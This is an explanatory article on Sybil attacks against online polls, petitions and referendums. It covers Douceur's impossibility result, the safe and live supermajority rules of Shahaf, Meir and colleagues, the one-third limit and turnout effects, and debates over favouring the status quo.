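# Sybil attacks on voting: how fake voter accounts can change online polls and referendums

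## What a Sybil attack on a vote is

In a Sybil attack, one actor tries to gain influence over a system by using many identities that the system treats as separate participants. In an online vote, the identities are usually accounts, and the influence comes from the extra ballots. Voting by head count assumes that each ballot represents one eligible person. Someone who votes from two hundred accounts violates that assumption without breaking into anything, because every ballot arrives through the normal form and the software adds the ballots up correctly.

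A fake voter is an account that casts a counted vote but does not represent a separate eligible person. A genuine voter is an eligible person who holds one vote. Researchers often call these "sybils" and "honest voters." An account can be a fake voter whether the attacker operates it by hand or with a program, such as one that uses a language model to answer as a person would.

### Where the term comes from, and what Douceur showed

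The name comes from John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. Douceur, a Microsoft researcher, credits Brian Zill with suggesting it and cites Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book *Sybil*, about a woman treated for what doctors then called multiple personality disorder. An older word, "pseudospoofing", had circulated on the Cypherpunks mailing list but never became common. Users of online forums call the fake accounts sock puppets.

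Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share work without a central server. Designers of such networks guard against faulty or hostile machines through redundancy, for example by storing a file on several computers so that no single one can destroy it. This protection fails if one computer poses as all of them. Douceur therefore asked whether a computer can establish, without a trusted authority to vouch for anyone, that two unfamiliar computers on the network are distinct.

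One way to check that strangers are separate machines is to give each a task that uses most of an ordinary machine's capacity, such as solving a computational puzzle by a short deadline or storing a large block of data. A machine that claims to be two must then do double the work. But machines differ in power, and an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest machine can pass for ten machines. The tests must also run at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can reuse the same capacity to pass the tests under any number of names, one after another.

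The other way is to accept a newcomer once enough already accepted identities vouch for it. An attacker who controls that many accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of fake ones. Timing matters again, because if 1,000 honest machines test newcomers at different times and 50 vouchers are enough, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of 50 machines and get 20 accepted.

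Without an authority, ruling out the attack would thus require that everybody have nearly equal resources, that tests run simultaneously across the whole system, and that each new identity be vouched for by more identities than there are bad machines. Douceur argued that a large network can't assume or create these conditions. Researchers still start from this result. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) restates it before discussing the price of fake identities.

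Douceur's theorem is about computers, so it needs some care when applied to voters. It shows that designers of a system without an authority have no realistic general way to rule out an attack, not that every such system will be attacked. People can also be met in person, and Douceur notes that ways of establishing a person's identity online generally depend on some contact in the physical world. The role of the authority does carry over to voting, and the authority may be hidden. A system that tells machines apart by their internet addresses relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and Douceur warned that an unrelated change in how they are assigned can remove the protection. The same is true of a poll that allows one vote per address or per phone number. Maleki and colleagues point out that one phone number can often verify several accounts, so the number of accounts may be a poor guide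 to the number of people behind them.

### Genuine voters, fake voters and the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) brought the problem into the theory of voting in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*. They modelled an electorate of genuine and fake voters in which everybody votes and the ballots don't show which voters are fake. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) allowed genuine voters to abstain but still assumed that every fake voter votes, because an attacker does the most harm by using all the fake accounts.

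In the threat model, one actor directs all the fake accounts, though the mathematics does not strictly require this. The analysis in both papers covers the most damaging votes the fakes could cast, and a single director is the simplest way those votes could arise. If two rivals controlled fakes on opposite sides, their votes would partly cancel out, so the model is pessimistic on this point.

What the attacker wants depends on the status quo, the present state of affairs, which stays in force if a proposal fails. A yes-or-no vote looks like a choice between two options of equal standing, but Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that it is a choice between the world as it is and a world that so far exists only on paper. Yes moves to the proposed state and No keeps the present one. Their example is a hospital. If a town votes on moving its hospital to a new site,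 No means that the hospital stays where it is. If the town has no hospital and votes on building one at that site, No means no hospital. The ballot paper could look much the same in both cases. (A question can also run the other way round, as in "Should the bridge stay closed?", where a Yes keeps things as they are. Here Yes always means the change.)

An attacker can try to force a change that the genuine majority rejects, or to block one that the majority wants. Meir and colleagues give an example with three genuine voters and two fake ones under simple majority. If two genuine voters prefer the status quo and one prefers the proposal, the fakes can vote Yes and the proposal passes by three to two. If two genuine voters want the change and one does not, the fakes can vote No and the change fails by three to two.

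Shahaf and colleagues define a standard for each danger. A voting rule is safe if fake voters cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine majority, and it is live if genuine voters can still change the status quo even when every fake voter opposes the change. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a rule that never changes anything is safe. Achieving both is harder, and how far it is possible depends on the share of voters who are fake.

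Both papers treat wrongly forcing a change as a worse error than wrongly blocking one, and they keep the status quo whenever the ballots leave room for doubt. A reader may not share this judgement. It is natural for a community with a working constitution, but less obviously right where people object to the status quo itself, because the rule gives some help to an attacker who only wants to prevent reform.

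### What counts as one voter

Online votes differ in what they count as a voter. The loosest form is the open poll, which anyone with an account or a link can enter, with no check against a list of eligible people. When Twitter introduced polls, it told its users, "You can vote on any poll". Discord, a chat service, suggests using its polls to pick the next game. On such platforms, each account counts as one voter. On a bare web page, each visit may count as one, and Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, imagine a voter who keeps refreshing the page and choosing the same option.

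An open poll has no defined electorate, so "genuine voter" can only mean any person who votes once. Even without fake votes, the result may not resemble public opinion. A professor interviewed for the University of Illinois' *Rather than measuring information, social media polls are indicators of public engagement* (2024) makes this point about political polls on social media, saying that if Donald Trump posts one, his followers are the people likely to answer it.

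Petitions usually specify who may sign. The UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work* says that only British citizens and UK residents may sign, once per petition. According to the House of Commons' *Privacy notice* (2025), the site collects a signer's name, email address, postcode, country, citizenship and internet address, partly to check eligibility and partly to stop people from signing twice. The notice does not list checking signers against a roll of citizens among these uses. In testimony on openparliament.ca (2014), a witness for the British e-petition service told Canadian parliamentarians that signers needed an active email account, a declaration that they qualified and, if they lived in the UK, a valid postcode. In practice, then, the site counted each email address with a declaration as one voter.

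A petition also differs from a yes-or-no vote because people can only sign in support. Fake signatures can push a British petition past 10,000, which brings a response from the government, or past 100,000, when Parliament considers it for a debate, but they cannot count against it. An opponent would have to discredit the signatures instead, for instance by adding some that are obviously fake.

Public comment rounds are not officially votes. Federal agencies in the United States publish about 3,700 proposed rules a year and generally have to invite comments on them. The *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov, the government's comment portal, says that "The comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters. Yet journalists, campaigners and officials add up the comments for and against and use the totals like poll results.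 These tallies count submissions, and *Federal Rulemaking* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, says the law does not require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify who they are. Agencies also display duplicates differently. Some post every copy, while one posts a single example with a total, so a reader of the website can easily get the wrong idea of how many people commented.

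Political parties, associations, cooperatives and online communities hold votes among their registered members. Each membership counts as one voter, so protection against fake voters depends largely on how hard it is to join. If joining takes only an email address and a minute's work, the vote is effectively an open poll. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), a design for self-governing software communities, states the usual requirement that each participant have exactly one account and so one vote.

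Some organisations that run on blockchains count tokens, a kind of tradable digital share, instead of members. If voting power is strictly proportional to tokens, spreading a holding over many accounts gains nothing. Many of these organisations dislike the power this gives to the rich, but a rule that gives large holders less than proportional weight lets them gain votes by splitting their tokens. Under a square-root rule, 100 tokens in one account carry 10 votes, but the same tokens in four accounts of 25 carry 20. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) proves that such splitting defeats every rule that favours small holders in this way.

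In a binding referendum, a defined electorate votes and the result has legal force. Each voter is a person on an electoral register, which the state draws up before the vote. The register does the job of Douceur's trusted authority. An attacker has to get invented people onto the register or vote in the names of people already on it, because opening accounts is not enough. The UK also keeps recall petitions, which can remove a sitting member of Parliament, off its petitions website. Local returning officers run them, and voters sign in person, by post or by proxy.

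### What is not a Sybil attack

Other ways of manipulating a vote produce similar headlines but need different remedies. If an intruder changes the stored totals or an official misreports them, the ballots are still sound, and a recount can expose the fraud. After a Sybil attack, a recount includes the same fake voters' ballots and gives the same wrong result.

Vote buying leaves the number of voters correct, because each ballot still belongs to an eligible person who sold it. The distinction from a Sybil attack is less clear when sellers hand over their logins and the buyer casts the votes, since one actor then operates many accounts. This is still vote buying, because each account has its own human owner, so no person is counted more than once and even a perfect check of account ownership would find nothing wrong. An account that someone opens in a stranger's name without the stranger's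 knowledge is a fake voter, even though the name is real.

Persuasion, even when dishonest, changes what genuine voters want, but the count still reflects what they want. Fake accounts are often used to persuade voters by making an opinion look popular before a vote. This is a Sybil attack on the discussion, and it becomes a Sybil attack on the vote only if the fake accounts cast ballots.

Organised campaigns by real people are easily mistaken for fakes. Industry associations, unions and conservation groups all send their members form letters to submit, so ten thousand identical comments may well come from ten thousand people who agree. Coordination among real participants can still distort a process. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a study of software that selects arguments for online deliberation, models coalitions of up to a quarter of the participants. Identity checks would not stop these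 coalitions, because every member is authenticated and nobody votes twice. The members plan which arguments to post and endorse in order to make those arguments more prominent.

An ineligible voter can cast a fake vote without carrying out a Sybil attack. The witness quoted on openparliament.ca conceded that a foreigner living abroad could have signed a British petition by making a false declaration. That signature would count as a fake vote because no eligible person made it. But if the foreigner signed only once, it would not be a Sybil attack, because one person would not be posing as several. Stopping it would require a check of citizenship or residence, since proof that each signer is a distinct person would let the foreigner through.

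### One person with two accounts

Under the definition used here, an eligible person who votes once from each of two accounts casts one genuine ballot and one fake one, and it does not matter which is which. This is true even though neither account votes more than once and a real person with a real opinion is behind both. Shahaf and colleagues speak of "fake or duplicate identities" for this reason. Bonifacio and Fioravanti's main condition concerns the same behaviour. They call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by adding copies of their own ballot. A stronger version also covers extra ballots that differ from the first.

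This is the smallest possible Sybil attack, and it can change the result only if the vote is tied or the margin is one vote. A member who has forgotten an old registration and votes again under a new one distorts the total as much as a deliberate cheat does, though few people would call that member an attacker.

The case is harder when many people do this independently. Suppose 60 people oppose a proposal and 40 support it, and each supporter votes from two accounts. The proposal passes by 80 to 60. Each supporter has made the smallest possible attack, but the result is the same as if one person had run 40 fake accounts. If the opponents also vote twice, the proposal loses by 120 to 80, the same proportions as if everyone had voted once, although half of all the accounts are now fake.

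Whether a second ballot from the same person is an attack depends mainly on what the organiser promised. If a website invites visitors to vote as often as they like, a second ballot breaks no rule and the total is a count of clicks. That ballot becomes an attack once somebody presents the total as a number of people.

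## How many fake votes change a yes-or-no decision

If a community has 1,000 genuine voters, of whom 480 want a change and 520 do not, and everyone votes, the change fails by 40 votes under simple majority. (Abstention makes an attack easier, so this is the community's best case.) Adding 40 fake Yes votes ties the count at 520, and a tie leaves the status quo in force, so an attacker needs 41 fake accounts to pass the change. Those accounts make up 3.9% of the 1,041 that vote.

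To force a change, an attacker needs one more fake voter than the margin by which genuine voters reject it. To block a change, the attacker needs only as many fake voters as the margin in its favor, because a tie keeps the status quo. If 520 genuine voters want the change and 480 do not, 40 fake No votes are enough to block it.

Shares are easier to work with than counts. Let σ be fake voters as a share of all voters, and let g be the share of genuine voters who want the change. Genuine voters make up 1 − σ of the electorate, so their Yes votes amount to g(1 − σ) of all votes. When every fake votes Yes, the Yes side has g(1 − σ) + σ, and the change passes if that exceeds one half. Solving for g gives

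g > (1/2 − σ)/(1 − σ).

With σ at 10%, the right-hand side is 0.4/0.9, or 44.4%. A change that 55% of genuine voters reject can therefore pass.

When the fakes vote No instead, the Yes share is g(1 − σ), so the change passes only if g > 1/(2(1 − σ)), which is 55.6% when σ is 10%. Both limits lie σ/(2(1 − σ)) away from one half. An attacker who controls a tenth of the votes can therefore decide the result either way when genuine support is between 44.4% and 55.6%. Lopsided questions are much harder to flip. When 70% of genuine voters oppose a change, the attacker needs more than 400 fakes for every 1,000 genuine voters to pass it, or about 28.6% of all votes.

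### Safety and liveness, stated exactly

In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon compare the result of a voting rule applied to all ballots, genuine and fake, with the result of a "base rule" applied to the genuine ballots alone. The base rule is the one the community would use if there were no fake voters. A voting rule is safe if it selects an alternative to the status quo only when the base rule would select the same alternative. For a yes-or-no question, the base rule is simple majority, so a safe rule passes a proposal only if more than half of the genuine voters support it.

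The condition applies only when a vote changes something. Liveness partly covers the case where nothing changes. Fakes resist a change most strongly by all voting No, and genuine voters push for it most strongly by all voting Yes, so a rule is live if a unanimous genuine electorate can outvote a unanimous block of fakes. This is a weak requirement, since a rule that needs 99% of genuine voters to agree before anything changes is still live.

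Simple majority is the benchmark because it is familiar, simple and supported by a theorem. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, it is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never turns the result against an option because a voter moved toward it, and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

Simple majority is live as long as fakes are less than half of the electorate, meaning genuine voters can still change the status quo. But a single fake makes it unsafe, because it can pass a change that a simple majority of genuine voters would not. If 1,000 genuine voters split 500 to 500, the status quo should stay, but one fake Yes vote makes the count 501 to 500 and the change passes.

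### The lowest safe threshold

As a remedy, Shahaf and colleagues propose requiring a supermajority that rises with the share of fakes, σ. A proposal passes only if its share of all votes exceeds 1/2 + σ/2. With 10% fakes, the threshold is 55%.

Suppose σn of the n voters are fake, and a proposal needs more than (1/2 + σ/2)n Yes votes to pass. If it passes, at most σn of its Yes votes are fake, so more than (1/2 − σ/2)n are genuine. Since there are (1 − σ)n genuine voters, more than half of them voted Yes.

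Any threshold below 1/2 + σ/2 can let a proposal pass without a genuine majority. Suppose all the fake voters and slightly less than half of the genuine voters vote Yes. The Yes share is then slightly less than σ + (1 − σ)/2, which equals 1/2 + σ/2. This share can still exceed the threshold if the electorate is large enough for the gap between the threshold and 1/2 + σ/2 to amount to a whole vote.

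To pass, the proposal needs more Yes votes than half the number of genuine voters plus the number of fakes. For the community with 1,000 genuine voters and 41 fakes, that means more than 541. The attack that succeeded under simple majority produced 521 Yes votes, so it now fails. If genuine voters split 500 to 500 and all the fakes vote Yes, the proposal gets exactly 541 votes and fails, but it would pass with one more genuine supporter.

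Meir and colleagues describe the same rule as adding one imaginary No vote for each fake voter and then applying simple majority. If all the fakes vote Yes, the added votes cancel theirs and the genuine voters decide the result.

### What the threshold costs

The added No votes are a burden when the fakes also vote No. The proposal then has only its genuine support, g(1 − σ), and must still exceed 1/2 + σ/2. Dividing by 1 − σ gives

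g > 1/2 + σ/(1 − σ).

Shahaf and colleagues call the second term the rule's conservatism. It is the support beyond one half that a change needs from genuine voters. With 10% fakes, it is one ninth, so a change needs the support of 61.1% of genuine voters. The researchers consider that reasonable for a community where fakes stay below 10%.

| Share of fake voters (σ) | Simple majority: fakes can force a change once genuine support exceeds | Simple majority: fakes can block a change unless genuine support exceeds | Safe threshold, as a share of all votes | Safe threshold: fakes can block a change unless genuine support exceeds |
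|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| 5% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| 10% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 71.4% | 65.0% | 92.9% |
| 33.3% | 25.0% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 100% (impossible) |

The last column rises faster than the others. Under simple majority, 41 fakes can block a change that has a genuine lead of up to 41 votes. Under the safe threshold, they can block one with a lead of up to 82, because the rule adds 41 votes to the required lead and the fakes cast 41 No votes. The supermajority stops the attacker from forcing a change but doubles the lead they can block, so people who prefer the status quo lose nothing under this rule.

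These figures are worst cases. If the 10% of fakes split evenly between Yes and No, the change needs 55.6% of genuine voters instead of 61.1%. But the organiser can't see how the fakes split, so they can guarantee only the worst-case figure.

### Why liveness fails from one third upward

When a third of all voters are fake, the safe threshold is two thirds of all votes. A change must exceed that threshold to pass, so it fails even if every genuine voter votes Yes, because they make up exactly two thirds of the electorate. With 40% fakes, the threshold is 70% and genuine voters are only 60%. The rule is still safe, as it is for any share of fakes, but the fake voters can block any change by voting No.

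A cleverer rule does not help. Meir and colleagues proved that no rule is both safe and live once fakes reach one third, and the reason is that ballots do not show who cast them. Imagine 900 voters, 300 of them fake, and suppose that some rule is live. Then there must be a set of ballots for which all 300 fakes vote No and the change still passes. That set contains at most 600 Yes votes, since there are only 600 genuine voters. Now take exactly the same ballots but let the 300 fakes be among the people who voted Yes. At most 300 of the 600 genuine voters support the change, which is not a majority. The rule receives the same ballots as before and must give the same answer, so the change passes and safety fails. (If the set had fewer than 300 Yes votes, all of them could be fake.)

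Shahaf and colleagues note that one third is also the threshold for computer networks that must reach agreement while some machines behave arbitrarily, a problem known as Byzantine failure. Meir and colleagues leave out the one-third condition when they restate the supermajority theorem, but it follows from their own more general result, so the omission looks like a mistake rather than a disagreement.

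Very small groups cross the limit easily. With three genuine voters and two fakes, fakes are 40% of the electorate. Meir and colleagues consider requiring more than 90% of the votes in such a group. A proposal then needs all five ballots to pass, so the fakes cannot force a change, but either one can block it. To outvote two fake No votes at that threshold, the group would need 19 genuine Yes votes.

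### Estimating the share of fake voters

All of this assumes that σ is known. To estimate it, Shahaf and colleagues suggest drawing voters uniformly at random and judging whether each one is genuine, for instance from their Facebook profile. Because a sample can understate σ, they recommend allowing a margin. The organiser can either choose a small probability and find a value that σ exceeds with only that probability, or add a fixed amount to the share of fake voters found in the sample.

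Suppose a checker examines 400 accounts and judges 20 to be fake. The estimated share of fakes is 5%, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points and a 95% confidence upper bound near 7%. A cautious organiser would use the upper bound and set the threshold for a change at 53.5% of all votes instead of 52.5%. This makes a change only slightly harder to pass. If the true share is 5% and all the fakes vote No, a change needs support from 56.3% of genuine voters instead of 55.3%.

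The margin allows for chance in which accounts are sampled, but not for the checker's mistakes. If the checker misses half of the fakes, the sample contained 40, the true share is 10%, and the safe threshold is 55%. At a threshold of 53.5%, a change can pass with 48.4% support among genuine voters if all the fakes vote Yes. A larger sample makes this worse. With 200 flagged accounts out of 4,000, the upper bound falls to about 5.6% and the organiser sets a threshold of 52.8%, although the true share is still 10%.

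Mistakes in the other direction matter as well. Let c be the share of fakes that the checker catches and w the share of genuine voters that the checker wrongly flags. The flagged share of the sample is then, on average, cσ + w(1 − σ), which rearranges to

σ = (flagged share − w)/(c − w).

If the checker catches half of the fakes and wrongly flags nobody, a flagged share of 5% means σ is 10%. If it also flags 2% of genuine voters, the same 5% means σ is about 6.3%. Shahaf and colleagues leave these errors out of their method. Correcting for them is easy algebra, but it requires values for c and w. Measuring c takes a set of accounts already known to be fake, and the fakes that can fool a checker are the least likely to be in that set. Experiments are needed to find out how many of them real checkers miss.

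An estimate can also be wrong because of timing. An attacker who knows that the organiser samples accounts in March can register the fakes in April, so the sample has to come from the accounts that take part in the vote in question. A community small enough to check every account can do better than sampling by removing the fakes it finds and setting the threshold for those it expects to have missed. If 10% of accounts are fake and the check catches half of them, 5 fakes remain for every 90 genuine voters, or 5.3% of the remaining accounts, and the safe threshold drops from 55% to 52.6%.

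### The objection that the rule favours whatever exists

Suppose a community has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them fake, and uses the safe threshold of 55%. Of its 900 genuine voters, 540 want a change and 360 do not. The fakes all vote No. The proposal gets 540 votes but needs more than 550, so it fails even though 60% of genuine voters support it. The organiser may also have overestimated the number of fakes. If all 1,000 accounts are genuine, a proposal with a majority of 545 to 455 still fails.

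Political theorists made this complaint about supermajorities long before anyone worried about fake accounts. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, put it in terms of a default option, which wins if nothing else reaches the required share, even if the default doesn't reach that share itself. In the example above, the status quo survives with the support of 40% of the genuine voters, and the rule doesn't test whether it could win 55%. Goodin and List quote Brian Barry's retort that it couldn't win that share. They argue that favouring the default is purely arbitrary unless somebody can justify the choice of default.

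The σ/2 supermajority is somewhat awkward for Shahaf and colleagues in particular. They use May's theorem to justify simple majority as the benchmark for what the genuine voters want, and one of the theorem's conditions is that the rule treat both options alike. The supermajority is meant to protect that benchmark, but it violates a condition that partly justifies the benchmark.

Goodin and List show that a voting rule can have at most two of three properties: minorities can veto a decision, the two options have equal standing, and the count never ends in a tie when one side has more votes. Simple majority has no minority veto. An ordinary supermajority rule doesn't give the options equal standing. Goodin and List develop an alternative that requires the same supermajority for either option and declares no decision if neither reaches it.

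A symmetrical rule sets the same threshold for Yes and No. If 10% of the ballots are fake, a Yes share above 55% proves that most genuine voters want the change, and a No share above 55% proves that most oppose it. Between 45% and 55%, either could be true, so "no decision" is an accurate result. But a town that reaches no decision on moving its hospital will usually leave it where it is. Goodin and List propose handing unresolved questions to another body, such as a court or a lower level of government. A community with fake voters could also clean up its membership list and vote again.

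A supermajority rule can also make the result depend on how the ballot question is worded. In many American states, citizens can force a vote on a law that the legislature has just passed. Ballotpedia's *California enacts changes to veto referendum ballot language* (2023) reports that a Yes vote in California used to keep the law, while in Alaska, Maine and Wyoming a Yes vote repeals it. Suppose Yes had to exceed 55% to win such a vote, and 53% of voters wanted to keep the law. If the question was whether to keep it, 53% would vote Yes and the law would be repealed. If the question was whether to repeal it, 47% would vote Yes and the law would stand. With the same voter opinions, the wording would determine both the winner and which side an attacker could more easily help with fake accounts.

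In September 2023, California replaced Yes and No with "Keep the law" and "Overturn the law". Labels like these allow the threshold to depend on what each option does rather than on the word Yes, but it is still unclear which option is the status quo. Ballotpedia quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the new wording, as arguing that voters take the legislature's place and consider a proposed statute afresh, so the status quo is having no statute. The new wording, however, presents the law as already existing.

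Legal details can complicate both readings. According to an analysis of the bill by California's Senate Committee on Elections and Constitutional Amendments (2023), the draft before it would have suspended a law once a referendum petition had enough valid signatures, until voters chose to keep it. "Keep the law" would then bring back into force a law that is on the books but suspended. Someone applying the σ/2 rule could therefore argue in good faith for protecting either side.

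Ballot wording also changes how genuine voters vote. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues gave survey respondents randomly chosen ballot wordings for five policies affecting minority rights. The framing of the status quo shifted support for a measure by 5 to 8 percentage points, with the largest shifts among the least informed respondents. Under simple majority, fake voters would have to make up roughly 9% to 14% of the electorate to shift the share of genuine support needed to win by the same amount.

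### Why no change is the default

The sybil-resilient rules build on work by Shapiro and Talmon, who give several reasons for treating the status quo differently from other options, besides the fact that it already exists. Voters always judge a proposal from their current situation, taking into account what the change would require. Shapiro and Talmon think that people compare a proposal with the present more reliably than they compare two hypothetical futures. The status quo is also unavoidable, unlike any proposal. They quote Clark Kerr, the American university president, who said that it "is the only solution that cannot be vetoed".

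These are good reasons to always let voters keep the status quo, but they do not by themselves show that keeping it should take fewer votes than changing it. Shapiro and Talmon's rule for a single proposal is simple majority, with only ties going to the status quo. Justifying the extra σ/2 also requires judging that wrongly forcing a change is worse than wrongly blocking one.

One argument for that judgement is that a blocked proposal can come back. Shapiro and Talmon argue that if voters prefer no law to a proposed one, the drafters can return with a better version. The delay also gives the community time to find some of the fake voters. Shahaf and colleagues also have a technical reason for using a default. Known results show that, without one, there is almost no usable voting rule under which fake votes gain nothing. Those results don't apply when there is a default.

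In *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023) defend higher thresholds for constitutional referendums because these votes tend to be irreversible, at least for some years, and leave the losing side with nothing. They know this is a minority view. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends against requiring a minimum turnout or the approval of a minimum share of registered voters. Montenegro required 55% for independence in 2006, the threshold the σ/2 rule gives for 10% fakes. In British Columbia in 2005, electoral reform won 57% of the vote but failed because it needed 60%, the threshold for 20% fakes. Qvortrup and Trueblood, however, treat these thresholds as tests of consensus, not as protection against fakes.

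How well their argument applies depends on what is at stake. It fits votes on secession or on selling a cooperative's only building. It fits poorly where delay does the damage, as when members vote on whether to repair a dam or remove a treasurer they suspect of theft. In those cases, wrongly blocking a change may be the mistake that nobody can undo. Shapiro and Talmon's example of a country writing its first constitution after a dictatorship shows another weakness. The default there is to have no constitution, which the voters never chose.

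Once a change passes, it becomes the status quo, and reversing it requires the same threshold. In the earlier example, the organiser believed that at most 7% of accounts were fake and set the threshold at 53.5%, but the true share was 10%. A change supported by 49% of genuine voters passes, because the fake votes bring its total to 54.1%. If the 51% who opposed it then call a vote to reverse it and the fake accounts vote No, the reversal fails unless 59.4% of genuine voters support it.

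## Low turnout and other voting rules

The σ/2 supermajority is safe only if every genuine voter votes. Suppose a community has 100 accounts, 15 of them fake, and 20 of the 85 genuine voters abstain. The other 65 and the 15 fakes cast 80 ballots. With 15% fakes, the threshold is 57.5% of the votes cast, so 47 Yes votes pass a change. If all 15 fakes vote Yes, the change needs only 32 genuine votes and can pass even if the other 53 genuine voters oppose it.

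The abstention share, μ, is the number of genuine voters who abstain divided by the number of all voters, genuine and fake. Here it is 20%, which is modest for an online vote. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents choose projects for the city to fund. Only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

### Virtual votes for the status quo

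Meir and colleagues handle abstention with the device they use for fakes, adding imaginary votes for the status quo before applying simple majority. Let τ be the number of these virtual votes as a share of the votes cast. If a share y of the ballots are Yes, the change passes when

y > (1 − y) + τ, or y > 1/2 + τ/2.

The rule is therefore equivalent to a supermajority requirement, and setting τ equal to σ gives the threshold for full turnout. If some voters abstain, the organiser has to add more virtual votes than there are fake accounts.

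How many more depends on what the abstainers think, which the ballots don't show. In the worst case for safety, every abstainer opposes the change and every fake votes Yes. A genuine majority is then certain only if the Yes votes exceed half the genuine voters plus all the fakes. As a share of all voters, that is (1 − σ)/2 + σ, or (1 + σ)/2. Votes cast are a share 1 − μ of all voters, so the rule is safe when (1 + τ)(1 − μ)/2 is at least (1 + σ)/2, which gives

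τ ≥ (1 + σ)/(1 − μ) − 1.

For the community of 100, the right-hand side is 1.15/0.8 − 1, or 43.75% of the 80 ballots, which adds 35 virtual No votes. That brings the total to 115, so a change needs 58 Yes votes. At least 43 of those are genuine, which is a majority of the 85 genuine voters even if all 20 abstainers are opposed. The rule is also live, because if all 65 active genuine voters vote Yes and the 15 fakes vote No, the change wins by 65 to 50.

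| Virtual votes added | Yes votes a change needs | Genuine supporters (of 85) with which it can pass if all fakes vote Yes | Active genuine voters (of 65) it needs if all fakes vote No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 26 (31%) | 41 (63%) |
| 15 | 48 | 33 (39%) | 48 (74%) |
| 35 | 58 | 43 (51%) | 58 (89%) |
| 50 | 66 | 51 (60%) | 66 (impossible) |

An organiser who finds 89% too demanding can accept partial safety. Meir and colleagues measure this by the share of genuine voters who would have to change their minds for the result to be right. With no virtual votes, a change can pass with 26 genuine supporters when it should have 43, so 17 people would have to switch. With 15 virtual votes, 10 people would have to switch.

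The 58-vote threshold does not depend on turnout. If all 85 genuine voters took part, a safe rule would still need 58 Yes votes, which is a bare genuine majority of 43 plus the 15 fakes. In the worst-case version, staying at home has the same effect as voting No. The rule in effect requires approval by a fixed share of the electorate, which the Venice Commission advises against in referendums for reasons unrelated to fakes.

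### The worst-case limit

A rule can be safe and live together only if the active genuine voters, a share 1 − σ − μ of the electorate, outnumber the Yes votes that safety requires, (1 + σ)/2. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

3σ + 2μ < 1.

Each fake counts three times because it replaces a possible genuine Yes vote and raises the number of Yes votes needed, while an abstainer only removes a possible Yes vote. In the community of 100, the sum is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85.

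Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule can exceed this limit. Their proof extends the argument for full turnout, in which two different electorates produce identical ballots. Take 100 accounts with 20 fakes, 25 abstainers and 55 active genuine voters, so that the sum is 1.1. A live rule must pass a change on some set of ballots in which all 20 fakes vote No, so at most 55 ballots are Yes. Suppose the ballots are the same, but the 20 fakes cast Yes votes and all 25 abstainers oppose the change. At most 35 of the 80 genuine voters then support it. Because the ballots are the same, the rule must still pass the change, against the genuine majority.

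Without an attacker (σ = 0), the limit becomes μ < 1/2. If at least half the members don't vote and nothing is known about their views, even a unanimous vote cannot prove that most members want the change.

### When the people who vote are a random sample

Meir and colleagues also consider a milder assumption, that those who vote are a random sample of the genuine voters. In a large electorate, the abstainers then divide between Yes and No in about the same proportions as the people who vote. The organiser no longer has to guard against 20 hidden opponents and needs only one virtual vote per fake to cancel the fakes' Yes votes. As a share of votes cast, that is σ/(1 − μ). Liveness still requires the active genuine voters to outvote the fakes and the virtual votes together, so 1 − σ − μ must exceed 2σ. The limit becomes

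3σ + μ < 1.

Moving μ to the other side gives 3σ < 1 − μ. Since every fake votes, 1 − μ is the share of accounts that vote, so the condition requires fakes to cast less than one third of the votes. This is the one-third limit for full turnout, applied to the votes cast instead of the electorate. In the community of 100, 15 virtual votes are enough and a change needs 48 Yes votes. Meir and colleagues again proved that no rule does better under the same assumption.

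| Abstention share (μ) | Fakes must be below (abstainers may all be opposed) | Fakes must be below (voters are a random sample) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 40% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| 50% | impossible | 16.7% |
| 75% | impossible | 8.3% |
| 90% | impossible | 3.3% |

In a small vote, a random sample can mislead by chance. If 45% of a large membership supports a change and 1,000 of them vote, the chance that at least half of the voters choose Yes is below 1%, by Hoeffding's inequality. With 100 voters, the chance of a Yes majority is about 13%. Meir and colleagues therefore guarantee safety in finite groups only with high probability, and the probability of a wrong result shrinks exponentially as genuine ballots increase.

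Bias is harder to deal with because more ballots don't reduce it. People who care about a proposal are more likely to vote on it, and their views may differ from those of people who don't vote.

This assumption makes a large difference in the Cambridge vote. If that vote is treated as a yes-or-no question and all 4,800 voters were genuine, then in the worst case no rule can be both safe and live even without fakes, because μ is 92.5% and 2μ alone is 1.85. If the 4,800 were also a random sample, the organiser could tolerate fakes making up just under a third of the votes cast, or fewer than 2,400 fake accounts. At full turnout, the same electorate could tolerate almost 32,000.

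Low turnout also reduces the number of fake accounts an attacker needs to swing a simple majority vote. Suppose 45% of Cambridge's eligible residents support a change, and so do 45% of those who vote. If all 64,000 vote, an attacker needs 6,401 fake accounts to pass it. If only 4,800 vote, the attacker needs 481, less than 1% of all accounts.

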